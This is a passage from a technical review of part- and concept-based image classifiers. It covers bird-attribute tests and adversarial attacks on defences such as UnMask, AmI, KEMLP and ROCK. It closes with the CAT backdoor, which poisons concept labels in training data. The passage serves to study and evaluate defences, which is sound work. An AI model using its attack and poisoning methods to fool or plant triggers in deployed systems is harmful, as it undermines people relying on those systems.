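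On 50 species absent from training, 17.7% of these certificates were wrong, at 43% coverage. At the same coverage, the error rate was 24.0% for the prototype model and 34.3% for a single network reading all the attributes. The researchers had developed this version, their fourth, on the same three selections of species. On three selections drawn later, the error rates rose to 22.0% for the isolated readers and 28.8% for the prototype model, so the isolated readers still did better.

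The system also had only the 50 new species to choose from. When it could choose any of the 200 species, 74% of its certificates for new birds were wrong. This post hoc result is closer to the FunnyBirds test, where familiar classes were always possible answers.

The stability rule also fails to account for rivals that might differ in a hidden region. In one picture with the head covered, it certified a black-footed albatross as a rusty blackbird from its body and tail. A stricter rule, added post hoc, allows for the possibility that any hidden region looks exactly as each rival would require, and it abstained on 98% of the pictures with covered heads.

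Even with small crops, a model can score a concept from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, built a model that scored each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, using whichever patch in the picture gave the highest score. When every bird of a species had the same concept labels, the chosen patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, and the model was often using the head to predict the body. With labels made separately for each picture, these figures were 59% and 46%. OCVE avoids this shortcut by fixing where each reader's crop comes from, but it needs marked part positions for training.

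### Birds with one attribute changed

Researchers can also create new combinations by editing familiar species. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. Given such a prompt, an ordinary image generator tends to draw a normal blue jay. To prevent this, they generated a second picture of a bird with a yellow crown at the same time and kept the two similar in the early steps of generation. An automatic checker then selected the best 50 of every 500 pictures, and people reviewed a sample.

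Bader and colleagues (ICCV 2025) measured how often concept models reported the new attribute and how often they correctly left out the old one. The last column shows accuracy for the same kinds of attribute on the original CUB photographs.

| Reader | New attribute reported | Old attribute left out | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
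| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| One network per concept | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

None of the concept models found the new attribute as often as a coin flip would. Averaging the two columns gives a fairer comparison, because a model that always answers "absent" scores 0% in the first and 100% in the second, which averages to 50%, the same as a coin flip. On this average, the concept embedding model beat chance with 66%, while the joint bottleneck scored 44%.

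The last column helps explain the failure. People who judged individual pictures agreed with CUB's species-wide labels only 79% of the time. Some of that disagreement is annotator error, but a model that matches the labels 96% of the time is probably predicting what the species usually has.

Newer designs have not solved the problem. Alshami and colleagues ran SUB on six concept models in 2026. On average, each found the new attribute in 28–34% of pictures and did not report the old one in 50–61%, although five of the six had a concept accuracy of 95–96% on CUB.

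Large-scale training helps only partly. Bader and colleagues also tested six models trained to match pictures with captions. Each model had to choose among all the options for an attribute. The best model chose the new attribute for 46.8% of pictures, compared with 9.3% by chance and 92.4% for people. The models chose the old attribute, which was no longer in the picture, 18–27% of the time.

Other researchers test the same weakness by asking models to count. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses generated pictures of 91 kinds of animal, each with an extra leg, to see whether a model counts the legs or gives the usual number. *CounterCount* (2026) sets up a similar conflict with parts such as ears and wheels, and attributes the problem to models giving more weight to knowledge learned from text than to the image.

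Ngo and colleagues ran their CUB readers on SUB as a post hoc test. The isolated readers scored the new attribute above the species' usual one in 55.9% of pictures, compared with 44.4% for the single network. The prototype model did so in 60.1%, but it also scored the unusual attribute higher in 31.6% of real photographs, where the usual one was normally correct, compared with 13.9% for the isolated readers.

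The readers preferred the new attribute in 71.9% of pictures when the change was outside the head, but in only 33.2% when it was on the head, where one reader had to predict 112 attributes from the same crop. That reader can still infer the eye colour from the beak, and λ doesn't measure shortcuts inside a region. Splitting the head among five smaller readers raised the figure to 42.0%, though this also gave the system more capacity. Even then, the readers almost never preferred a changed eye colour.

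## Attacks on checks added to an existing classifier

A part reader can make mistakes on unfamiliar birds, and an attacker deliberately looks for pictures that will fool it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. When a check runs beside the classifier, the attacker has to change the label and get the new label past the check. How much harder that is depends on what the attacker knows and can change.

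### What the attacker knows

Freitas and colleagues distinguish three threat models, which are sets of assumptions about the attacker:

- A white-box attacker knows every detail of the classifier and the defence.
- A gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence.
- A black-box attacker has no access to either. Such an attacker can still build a similar model and alter pictures to fool it, because the same pictures often fool the real one.

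An adaptive attack is designed to get past a defence that the attacker knows about. A gray-box attacker doesn't know about the defence, so a gray-box test shows whether ordinary attacks get past it, but not whether adaptive attacks would.

A threat model also limits how much the attacker can change the picture. One common limit restricts the change to each pixel, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Another restricts the overall change to the picture, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

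### Comparing the parts with the label

UnMask, the defence in the bicycle example, works in five steps:

1. The classifier outputs a label, such as "bird".
2. Mask R-CNN, a standard network for finding and outlining objects, looks for parts instead of whole objects. Freitas and colleagues trained it on photographs with outlines of 44 kinds of part.
3. UnMask compares these parts with the table's list for "bird", using the overlap score described earlier, which is called the Jaccard similarity, s.
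4. It converts this into a distance, d = 1 − s, and compares it with a threshold t. If d is below t, it accepts the label. Otherwise it reports an attack.
5. After reporting an attack, it relabels the picture as the class whose list is most similar to the detected parts.

(The paper's prose reverses the comparison in step 4, and its algorithm reverses the one in step 5, but the purpose of each step makes the right direction clear.)

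The bicycle shares no parts with "bird", so its distance is 1, the largest possible. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Freitas and colleagues tested UnMask on photographs from Flickr, each showing one kind of object. Half were unaltered, and half had been altered in attacks that fooled the classifier. UnMask detected 96.75% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9.66% of the unaltered photographs. These figures are for one type of attack, one strength and one threshold, and for three classes that shared only about 7% of their parts.

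UnMask was worse at detecting attacks when the classes had more parts in common. It did better with five classes that shared 24% of their parts than with three that shared 50%, so the overlap seems to matter more than the number of classes. A bus and a car, for example, both have doors, headlights, mirrors and windows, so if an attack makes the classifier call a bus a car, most of the expected parts are still there.

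Freitas and colleagues argue that a user needs good performance only on classes that share few parts, because confusing a car with a person matters more than confusing a dog with a cat. They suggest choosing such classes. But the task often determines the classes. A road-sign recogniser has to distinguish a speed limit of 20 from one of 120, and those signs have the same shape and border.

Relabelling also worked fairly well. UnMask gave the right label to 68–92% of attacked pictures, depending on the attack, in tests with the low-overlap classes and one standard network as the classifier. The unprotected classifier was right for at most 31%. Averaged over all the tests, UnMask was 31 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures. That comparison favours UnMask, because adversarial training is a defence against white-box attackers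 and the tests of UnMask included none.

### When attacks are rare

Half the pictures in the detection test were attacks. At that rate, about 91% of UnMask's alarms would be real. Most systems receive far more harmless inputs than attacks, so a smaller share of the alarms would be real in normal use.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and UnMask catches about 97 of them. It also flags 9.66% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which is about 9,650 false alarms. Only 97 of the 9,747 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, q the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

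rq / (rq + (1 − r)f)

In this example, half the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate, with no loss of detection.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged pictures. If a person reviews each one, they will see about 100 harmless pictures for every attack. If UnMask relabels the picture instead, a false alarm may do no harm, since relabelling was right for 94% of unaltered pictures in the low-overlap test. But the pictures that trigger false alarms are probably harder than average, because their detected parts fit the label badly.

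### Attacks that ignored the check

In all of these tests the attacker was gray-box and did not know that UnMask existed. Freitas and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily change a label but would find it much harder to change all the visible parts to match. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Mask R-CNN is itself a neural network, and two of UnMask's designers had earlier published an attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector that Mask R-CNN extends.

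Any wrong label also counted as a success for the attacks. An attacker who knew about the check could choose a label that shares parts with the real object, such as "motorbike" for a bicycle, and would then have fewer parts to disguise.

An attack can weaken the check without targeting it. Relabelling accuracy fell from 94% on unaltered pictures to 68% under the most damaging attack, which targeted only the classifier. The altered pixels evidently caused errors in the part detector as well.

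The same thing happened with driving scenes in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), which compared a model that draws boxes around objects with a model that traces their outlines. The check counts how many boxes and outlines agree in position and label, and reports an attack when too few do. One attack aimed only at a box-drawing model cut its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18, and also cut the score of a related outlining model from 19.8 to 1.5.

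The check still worked because the two models failed in different ways. Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models and measured how often an attacked picture looked more suspicious than a clean one. It did so more than 85% of the time for every pair, and 99.9% of the time for the best pair. They call their attacker white-box, but each attack targeted only one of the two models. An attacker who targeted both could try to make the models' mistakes agree, and the results don't show how hard that would be.

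### Did the classifier use the face?

UnMask checks whether the expected parts are in the picture, but not whether the classifier used them. In 2018, Tao and colleagues presented AmI (short for "Attacks meet Interpretability"), a defence for face recognition that was meant to check the latter. Its premise was that a correct identification should depend on features people recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

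*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) describes how AmI checks a face-recognition network. To find the neurons that respond to a nose, AmI replaces the nose in one face with other people's noses and records which neurons change. It then puts the original nose on other faces and records which neurons stay the same. The neurons recorded in both steps are the "witnesses" for the nose. AmI then makes a copy of the network, strengthening the witnesses and weakening the other neurons. If the copy and the original identify different people, AmI rejects the picture, on the assumption that the original answer depended on something other than recognisable features.

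AmI's designers reported detection rates of about 90% or more for several attacks. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found a detection rate of 0% for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong identity. Carlini designed the attacks against the original network alone and tried again whenever AmI rejected a picture. Every picture eventually got through, after a median of 25 attempts. By comparison, AmI flags 9.9% of ordinary pictures.

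If every attempt had the same chance of getting past AmI, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 3%. AmI would then reject about 97% of single attempts but offer almost no protection against someone who could keep trying. Carlini's attacker didn't need to understand the defence, but did need to find out whether each picture had passed.

Ma and colleagues dispute part of this. They reproduced the 0% with AmI's default settings, but found that the result depended on a setting called β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses. In the code, AmI multiplies a witness's value by

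2.15 − e^(−x/β)

where x is the neuron's distance above a minimum, measured in standard deviations. For a neuron with x = 2, the default β of 60 gives a factor of 1.18, and a β of 5 gives 1.48. With β at 5, AmI flagged all the attacks that had got past the default version.

This shows that Carlini's pictures don't fool every version of AmI, but the retuned version may still be insecure. Ma and colleagues re-tested pictures that Carlini's method had selected for passing the default version, and nobody in this exchange designed an attack against the retuned one.

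*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers, gives a stronger reason for doubt. Ma and Ye ran the retuned version on 6,705 attempted attacks. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the original network, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that had not. The stronger setting changes the second copy so much that it disagrees with the original on almost every input. Ma and Ye argue that evaluations should count false alarms as well as missed attacks, and by that standard the retuned AmI is close to useless.

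They also had to use a different β for different attacks to match the detection rates that AmI's designers had reported. The default β detected 19% or 40% of pictures with an adversarial patch, depending on the version of the attack, while a β of 8 gave the reported 97% and 98%. A defender can't choose β this way without knowing which attack is coming. In a few examples, the result changed with the operating system and software framework.

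### Rules about road signs

A system can also use the checks to correct the answer instead of rejecting it. KEMLP, a road-sign recogniser by Gürel and colleagues, combines a main classifier with 18 smaller models that detect shapes, borders and symbols. It covers 12 types of German sign and has two rules for each.

A preventive rule states necessary evidence, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. A permissive rule states sufficient evidence. The octagon is also sufficient here, because no other sign in the set has that shape. Six of the 12 sign types have a unique border. The permissive rules for the other six use the sign's content, such as the digits "50" or an arrow.

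An older, non-neural method separates the border from the symbols, so the border readers receive only the border's pixels and the content readers receive only the symbols' outlines. Gürel and colleagues trained the permissive readers to avoid reporting evidence that wasn't there, even if they missed some real evidence, and the preventive readers to avoid wrongly reporting that evidence was missing.

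The main classifier was right for 99.4% of ordinary signs, so standard training would have given it nearly all the weight. To prevent this, Gürel and colleagues randomly changed its output in some training examples, which made the rules useful. They reported results for the share of changed examples that worked best against each kind of attack. A deployed system would have to fix this share in advance, but KEMLP also beat the main classifier when they fixed it at 50%.

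Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 40 pictures of stop signs with stickers that earlier researchers had designed to fool the main classifier. The classifier alone was right for 5% of the pictures, and KEMLP was right for 87.5%. They added the stickers digitally, so the test didn't cover changes in viewing angle or surroundings.

They also altered pixels across the whole picture. In one test, the attacker had full access to the main classifier but ignored the rules and the other readers. In another, the attacker trained a substitute network to imitate the whole system's output, then attacked the substitute. The table shows accuracy.

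| Largest change to a pixel | Main classifier alone, under direct attack | KEMLP, attack on main classifier | KEMLP, attack on substitute for whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 89.8% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 76.2% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 56.1% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 37.5% |

The rules helped in every row, at a cost of about one point of accuracy on unaltered signs. But the last column suggests that the attack on the whole system was weak. A good attack on all of KEMLP should do at least as much damage as an attack on one component, and this one did less. (The two columns use different weights for the rules, so the comparison is rough.)

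Gürel and colleagues used a substitute because some of KEMLP's steps block the usual attack, which follows smooth changes in a model's output. Freitas and colleagues note that attackers have got past such steps in other systems by replacing them with smooth approximations. For part-based classifiers, researchers have attacked the whole model, which is a harder test.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that adding rules can make the system more accurate under attack. In the simplest case, the main classifier is right on every ordinary input and wrong on every attack, and there are n permissive and n preventive readers of equal quality. Each reader reports decisive evidence with probability t when it should and f when it shouldn't. Accuracy is then at least

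1 − e^(−2n(t − f)²)

With n = 10, t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, this is 99.3%, even though no single reader is very reliable. The proof assumes that the readers make independent errors and are equally reliable under attack. An attacker who knows about the readers would try to make many of them fail on the same picture, and their errors would then not be independent.

### A guarantee against a restricted attacker

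The tests so far show how a defence performed against particular attacks. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, instead calculated an upper bound on what any attack within certain limits could achieve, even if the attacker knew everything about the networks.

The system classifies photographs of primates. It has 25 networks, called sensors, one for each of 18 kinds of animal and seven larger groups. Some rules require members of one class to belong to another, so a gorilla must be a great ape. Other rules make two classes mutually exclusive, so nothing can be both a great ape and a lesser ape. A probabilistic model combines the sensors' outputs and assigns lower probability to combinations that break a rule.

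The guarantee has two stages. The first limits how far an attack can move each sensor. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the sensor's outputs. If the average is p, the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can change the picture by at most C in total, the output cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For p = 0.9, this limit is 0.61 when C equals σ, so the sensor still favours the right answer. When C is twice σ, the limit is 0.24 and the attacker may be able to reverse it.

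The second stage estimates how far the final answer could move if every attacked sensor took the worst value within its limits. Yang and colleagues prove that calculating this exactly is infeasible in general, so they use an estimate that never understates the shift. The system certifies an answer if a shift of the estimated size wouldn't change it.

The table shows the share of test cases in which the system was certain to stay right, with σ = 0.5.

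| Sensors attacked | With rules, C = 0.5 | Single network, C = 0.5 | With rules, C = 1 | Single network, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9% | 47.6% | 73.1% | 16.8% |
| 20% | 74.1% | 47.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 47.4% | 43.5% | 16.1% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The top rows make the rules look more valuable than they are. The single network's results hardly change with the share of sensors attacked, presumably because the attack always reaches it. So when 10% of the sensors are attacked, the rows compare a network under attack with a system in which nearly all the sensors are untouched.

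The larger problem is that Yang and colleagues let the attacker alter the input to only some of the sensors, which they selected at random. All 25 networks process the same photograph, so altering it changes the input to every one of them. The restriction would make more sense if each sensor had its own camera.

A certified answer can also be wrong, since the certificate only means that an attack within the limits can't change it. With half the sensors attacked and C = 0.5, the system with rules certified 64.0% of answers, but only 55.8% of answers were both certified and right. About one in eight of its certified answers was therefore wrong, whereas every answer that the single network certified was right. The wrong certified answers make up 8.2% of all answers, which is hard to reconcile with the system's error rate of 5.7% without an attack, because a certified answer that is wrong under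 attack must also be wrong without one.

The rules also can't separate closely related classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker completely fools the gorilla sensor, the system may be unable to tell a gorilla from an orangutan or a chimpanzee. All three are great apes, so the rule that a gorilla must be a great ape doesn't help distinguish them.

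## Attacks on classifiers built from parts or concepts

When a check runs alongside a classifier, an attacker can change the label without changing the parts. The attacker can't do this if the classifier computes its label from the parts, because the label then changes only when the reported parts do. Researchers have attacked such classifiers with full knowledge of how they work, which tests UnMask's premise that parts are harder to fake than a label.

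### Parts without extra training

Sitawarin and colleagues built their two part-based classifiers entirely from smooth steps, so an attacker can calculate how every pixel affects the label. The downsampled model, which has a four-by-four grid for each part, makes the part scores at each pixel add up to 1, which stops a few pixels from outweighing all the others. The bounding-box model, which has five numbers for each part, weights pixels by their scores when it calculates a part's centre and spread.

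They tested both models on Part-ImageNet, about 24,000 photographs that they sorted into 11 broad classes, such as quadrupeds and reptiles. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all four.

After ordinary training, the part-based models classified about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones. ResNet-50 also misclassified every attacked picture. Making the label depend on the parts gave no protection by itself, because the segmenter was just as easy to fool as any other network. After an attack aimed only at the segmenter, it assigned fewer than 10% of pixels to the right part.

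### Adding adversarial training

The part-based models did much better after training on attacked pictures. Written out, the weighted sum of errors that both stages minimise is

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

where L_class is the labelling error, L_parts is the segmentation error and c is the weight. For each training picture, the researchers searched for the small change that most increased L_class. They then calculated both errors on the altered picture, so the segmenter learned to find the right parts in a picture designed to produce the wrong label.

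They also used TRADES, a method that adds a penalty when a model's outputs differ between the original and altered pictures. Up to a point, a larger penalty makes the model harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-50 | Downsampled | Bounding-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% / 0.0% | 95.2% / 0.0% | 95.4% / 0.0% |
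| Standard adversarial training | 74.7% / 37.7% | 85.6% / 39.4% | 86.5% / 39.2% |
| TRADES, matched at about 90% on unaltered pictures | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.9% / 19.8% | 90.8% / 24.1% |

With standard adversarial training, the part-based models gained 11 or 12 points on unaltered pictures but less than two under attack. In the TRADES row, the bounding-box model was right for three times as many attacked pictures as ResNet-50, but that ratio depends on the accuracy at which the models are matched. When both were about 85% accurate on unaltered pictures, the bounding-box model was right for 39.0% of attacked pictures and ResNet-50 for 27.5%. That is still a clear advantage, but the bounding-box model was wrong for about 60% of the attacked pictures.

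A weak attack can make any model look robust, so Sitawarin and colleagues tested the strength of their attacks. When they raised the limit on how much each pixel could change from 8 to 32, accuracy fell below 2%, as it should if the attack works. An attack that used only the model's final label left the downsampled model right for 71.0% of pictures, compared with 39.4% under AutoAttack. This suggests that the model didn't look robust merely because it blocked attacks that use its internal calculations.

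### Does the attacker need to fake the parts?

Sitawarin and colleagues designed attacks on the segmenter. The simplest was meant to cause errors in the label and the parts at the same time, and it worked less well as they put more weight on the parts. The downsampled model's accuracy was 45.4% under a basic attack on the label alone, 50.4% with equal weight on the label and the parts, and 57.5% with 90% of the weight on the parts.

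A two-stage attack came closer to deliberately faking the parts. It first chose the part outlines of an object from a random wrong class and altered the picture to make the segmenter's output match them as closely as possible. It then attacked the label, starting from the altered picture. This reduced accuracy to 44.0%, slightly lower than the basic attack did, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.4% without targeting the parts.

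Faking every part seems harder than faking a label, but the attacker doesn't have to fake them all. The small final classifier will output the wrong class long before the segmenter has every pixel wrong, so further effort on the remaining pixels is wasted.

Sitawarin and colleagues looked at the segmenter's output for a sample of attacked pictures. In the successful attacks, the outlines of the parts and the boundary with the background stayed roughly right, but the segmenter assigned most of the object's pixels to parts of another class. For example, a dog's head might keep its shape but be labelled as a reptile's head.

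This is a problem for an evidence check that relies on the same segmenter. If the attack makes the model label a dog as a reptile and its parts as reptile parts, the parts and the label agree. The part masks were also wrong in most misclassified pictures, but the researchers didn't measure how often those masks would have passed a check against the wrong label. A separately trained part reader might still detect a dog's head, unless the same altered pixels fooled it too.

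### What the part labels contribute

As the background tests suggested, most of these models' gain on unaltered pictures comes from the part labels used in training, so reporting the parts may not be what makes the models better. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried other labels and designs, all with standard adversarial training.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
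| Downsampled, no outlines in training | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Downsampled, outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Downsampled, outlines of parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Trained on part outlines, but the classifier bypasses the masks | 86.1% | 38.9% |

Outlining whole objects gave about three quarters of the gain that outlining their parts did. The last model in the table predicts the parts as a side task, but its final classifier uses the network's internal features instead of the masks. It did just as well. Learning about parts evidently helped, but making the label depend on the predicted parts added no measurable benefit.

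The arrangement of the parts didn't matter much either. When the researchers reduced each mask to a single number recording how much of a part is present but not where, accuracy was the same as with a four-by-four grid. Such a model would treat a picture of a dog with its head attached to the wrong end of its body as almost normal.

### Rules about which parts touch

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, put the arrangement of parts into written rules. Their system, ROCK, has no learned final classifier. It works in four steps:

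1. A segmenter assigns each pixel to a part of some class or to the background.
2. For each class, ROCK keeps the largest connected region of each part and discards stray fragments.
3. It checks a list of links that people wrote for the class. A bird's head should touch its torso, for example.
4. It adds up the segmenter's confidence in the linked parts and chooses the class with the highest score.

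The score for class c is

S_c = Σ N_r · m_r · P_r / Σ N_r

Here m_r is 1 if the two parts in link r touch and 0 if they don't, P_r is the total confidence over the pixels of those two parts, and N_r is how often the link occurs in the training pictures. Suppose a bird has two possible links. The head-torso link occurs 80 times in training and has a confidence of 500, and the torso-wing link occurs 20 times and has a confidence of 300. If both pairs of parts touch, the score is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 300 = 460. The score falls to 400 if only the wing link is broken, and to 60 if only the head link is broken.

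The test for whether two parts touch has a yes-or-no result, so an attacker can't follow its gradient, as they could with the previous models. Li and colleagues instead designed five attacks on the rest of the system. The table shows ROCK's accuracy on ten classes of everyday objects and animals, with attacks limited to 1 brightness step per pixel, and on 125 ImageNet classes, with a limit of half a step. The limits are this small because ROCK had no adversarial training in this test.

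| Aim of the attack | 10 classes | 125 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the parts in another picture | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Make the parts wrong in any way | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| Turn every part into background | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| Give each pixel a random part | 29.0% | 35.8% |
| Lower the score directly, ignoring the touching test | 28.2% | 31.3% |

Imitating another object's parts was the least effective attack on both datasets, which is the most direct support for the claim that faking parts is hard. (On a simpler task, telling faces from bodies, imitation was the most effective.) But the attacker didn't need to imitate parts. Scrambling them was enough to get a wrong answer, because ROCK always outputs the class with the highest score, however low that score is. A system that can abstain might give no answer when the parts are scrambled, leaving the attacker with the harder job of imitation,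 but none of these experiments tested that.

Under the most effective of the five attacks, ROCK classified 28.2% of the pictures correctly in the ten-class test, while three ordinary networks classified 2.7% to 5.4% correctly. With 125 classes, ROCK's accuracy was 31.3%, compared with 20.2% to 23.1% for the ordinary networks.

### How far to trust ROCK's lead

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that ROCK's yes-or-no step may have led to an overestimate of its robustness. Their warning carries some weight because two of them helped design ROCK.

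ROCK's results also call for caution, because much of its advantage comes from its rules, the one step that the attacks couldn't follow. A better attack on that step might remove some of the advantage. In the ten-class test, a version without the rules, which only added up the confidence in each class's parts, classified 19.4% of attacked pictures correctly. The rules raised this to 27.5%, and the weighting by frequency then added a little more. The rules also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by nearly four points.

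Attacks that only query the model avoid this obstacle, but they can be weak for other reasons. One such attack, SPSA, estimates the effect of each change by trying many random ones. When SPSA could change each pixel by up to 8 steps, ROCK still classified 52.3% of pictures correctly in the ten-class test, compared with about 10% for the ordinary networks. Yet AutoAttack, using the most effective of the five designs, reduced ROCK's accuracy to 5.7% with a limit of only 2 steps. Any change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so SPSA missed attacks that exist.

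After adversarial training, ROCK's lead over ResNet-50 was smaller. With a limit of 8 and the standard method, ROCK correctly classified 26.8% of attacked pictures in the ten-class test, compared with 25.4% for ResNet-50. With 125 classes, the figures were 11.8% and 10.5%. These gains of just over one point are close to what Sitawarin and colleagues found. The strongest training method widened the gaps to between five and six points.

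### Part labels for a thousand classes

Both systems used small datasets because few photographs have labelled parts. PartImageNet++ provides more than 406,000 outlines of about 3,300 types of part, covering 100 photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most of the outlines are new, and 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work.

Some objects have few parts to check. Nearly half of the pictures have only one or two outlines. A flatworm doesn't divide naturally into parts, so its only "part" is the whole animal, and a rule requiring that part would only check whether the picture shows a flatworm.

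Li and colleagues used the outlines to train a segmenter, which then labelled the parts in the more than one million other training pictures in ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of these pictures, with extra layers that predicted the parts, and removed those layers after training.

Using part labels raised the network's accuracy from 67.1% to 67.8% on unaltered pictures. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.1% with a per-pixel limit of 4 and from 12.6% to 13.6% with a limit of 8. These small gains also appeared in two tests that instead limited the total change to the picture. Training on the hand-drawn outlines alone reduced accuracy to 33.0% with a per-pixel limit of 4, possibly because the network memorised the labelled pictures.

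They also built a two-stage version in which the label depended on the reported parts. It had more than twice as many parameters and was slightly less accurate under the same two attacks, at 38.7% and 13.0%. This agrees with the earlier result for the model that bypassed its masks. Part labels can make a classifier slightly harder to fool, but the best design at this scale discards the part reports before anyone could check them.

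On the 11 broad classes that Sitawarin and colleagues used, the new model correctly classified 43.7% of attacked pictures, compared with 39.4% for their model. Li and colleagues caution that the two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

### Ignoring a patch

An attacker can also put a conspicuous patch on part of a picture and leave the rest untouched. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested compositional networks against such patches in *Robustness Out of the Box*. For each class, these networks learn which local features usually appear at each position. The features work like parts, but nobody names or labels them.

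At every position, the network compares whether what it finds is better explained as part of the object or as something covering it. If a covering is the better explanation, the network ignores that position. In one picture, an attacker had added patches that showed wheels in the wrong places, and the network treated them as obstructions instead of as evidence for a vehicle.

The attackers could query the model as they searched for a good patch, but had no access to its internal calculations. Cosgrove and colleagues measured how often each attack made a model misclassify pictures it had previously classified correctly. On a dataset of vehicles and other everyday objects, one attack used a single patch covering up to 10% of the picture. It succeeded on 99.6% of pictures with an ordinary network, 75.4% with a network trained on patches, and only 18.0% with the compositional network. On unaltered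 pictures, the compositional network was about as accurate as the ordinary one (98.2% against 98.8%).

Larger or more scattered attacks succeeded more often. A second method, which assembles patches from a library of textures, succeeded for 7.8% of pictures with one patch and 49.2% with eight patches of the same total size. When a single patch could cover half the picture, the method succeeded for 71.8%.

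Even without an attack, the compositional network classified only 61.7% of German traffic signs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. The compositional network had learned features common to all speed limit signs instead of the digits that distinguish them. Cosgrove and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, fine-tuning, trained the local features to predict the class, which produced separate features for signs such as "30" and "70". The second classified each sign with an ordinary network first and used the compositional network only when the ordinary network's confidence was low.

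The attack success rates can't be compared directly here because they leave out signs that a model got wrong before the attack. Multiplying each model's accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives the percentage of all signs the model still got right. The patches covered up to 1% of the picture.

| Model | No attack | Texture patches | Random-search patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.2% | 9% | 7% |
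| Ordinary network trained on patches | 95.5% | 19% | 20% |
| Compositional network | 61.7% | 47% | 35% |
| With fine-tuning | 75.9% | 45% | 27% |
| With fine-tuning, handing over below 99% confidence | 85.1% | 54% | 29% |
| With fine-tuning, handing over below 95% confidence | 93.0% | 33% | 23% |

The last model almost matches the ordinary network on unaltered signs, but it loses much of the protection against patches. If a patch makes the ordinary network confidently wrong, the compositional network never receives the sign. The 99% threshold, used with softened confidence scores, is a better compromise.

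Cosgrove and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "uncertain" when much of the object seems covered. This is a sensible use of the network's map of obstructions, though the map sometimes marks ordinary background too. They didn't test how many correct answers this rule would replace with "uncertain". They also didn't test an attacker with full access to the network, who could design a patch that the network classifies as part of the object.

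### Poisoned concepts

In the attacks so far, the attacker alters only the picture. In a backdoor attack, they tamper with the training data so that the finished model works normally until it receives a secret trigger. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAT, a backdoor attack on concept bottleneck models. Its trigger is a particular combination of concept values, such as a set of bird attributes that rarely occur together.

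The attacker must be able to change both the concept labels and the class labels of some training examples. The basic attack builds its trigger from concepts that are only weakly related to the target class, which makes the changes harder to notice. A stronger version, CAT+, picks the concept values that best steer the model towards that class.

On the CUB birds, the trigger used 20 of 116 concepts. With 2% of the training examples poisoned, CAT succeeded for 24% of test birds and CAT+ for 78%. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 59% and 93%. Accuracy without the trigger fell from 80.7% to about 80% with 2% poisoned and to about 75% with 10%, so heavy poisoning might be noticeable. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, CAT+ was no better than CAT, and both reached about 65% with 10% poisoned. Success also varied widely by target class.

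Lai and colleagues obtained these high success rates by writing the trigger directly into the list of concept scores, which skips the hardest step for a real attacker. Someone who can only supply a photograph would have to make the model produce all 20 chosen values from the image. Lai and colleagues call this an open problem and offer only preliminary examples of a solution. It is much the same problem as faking an object's parts.

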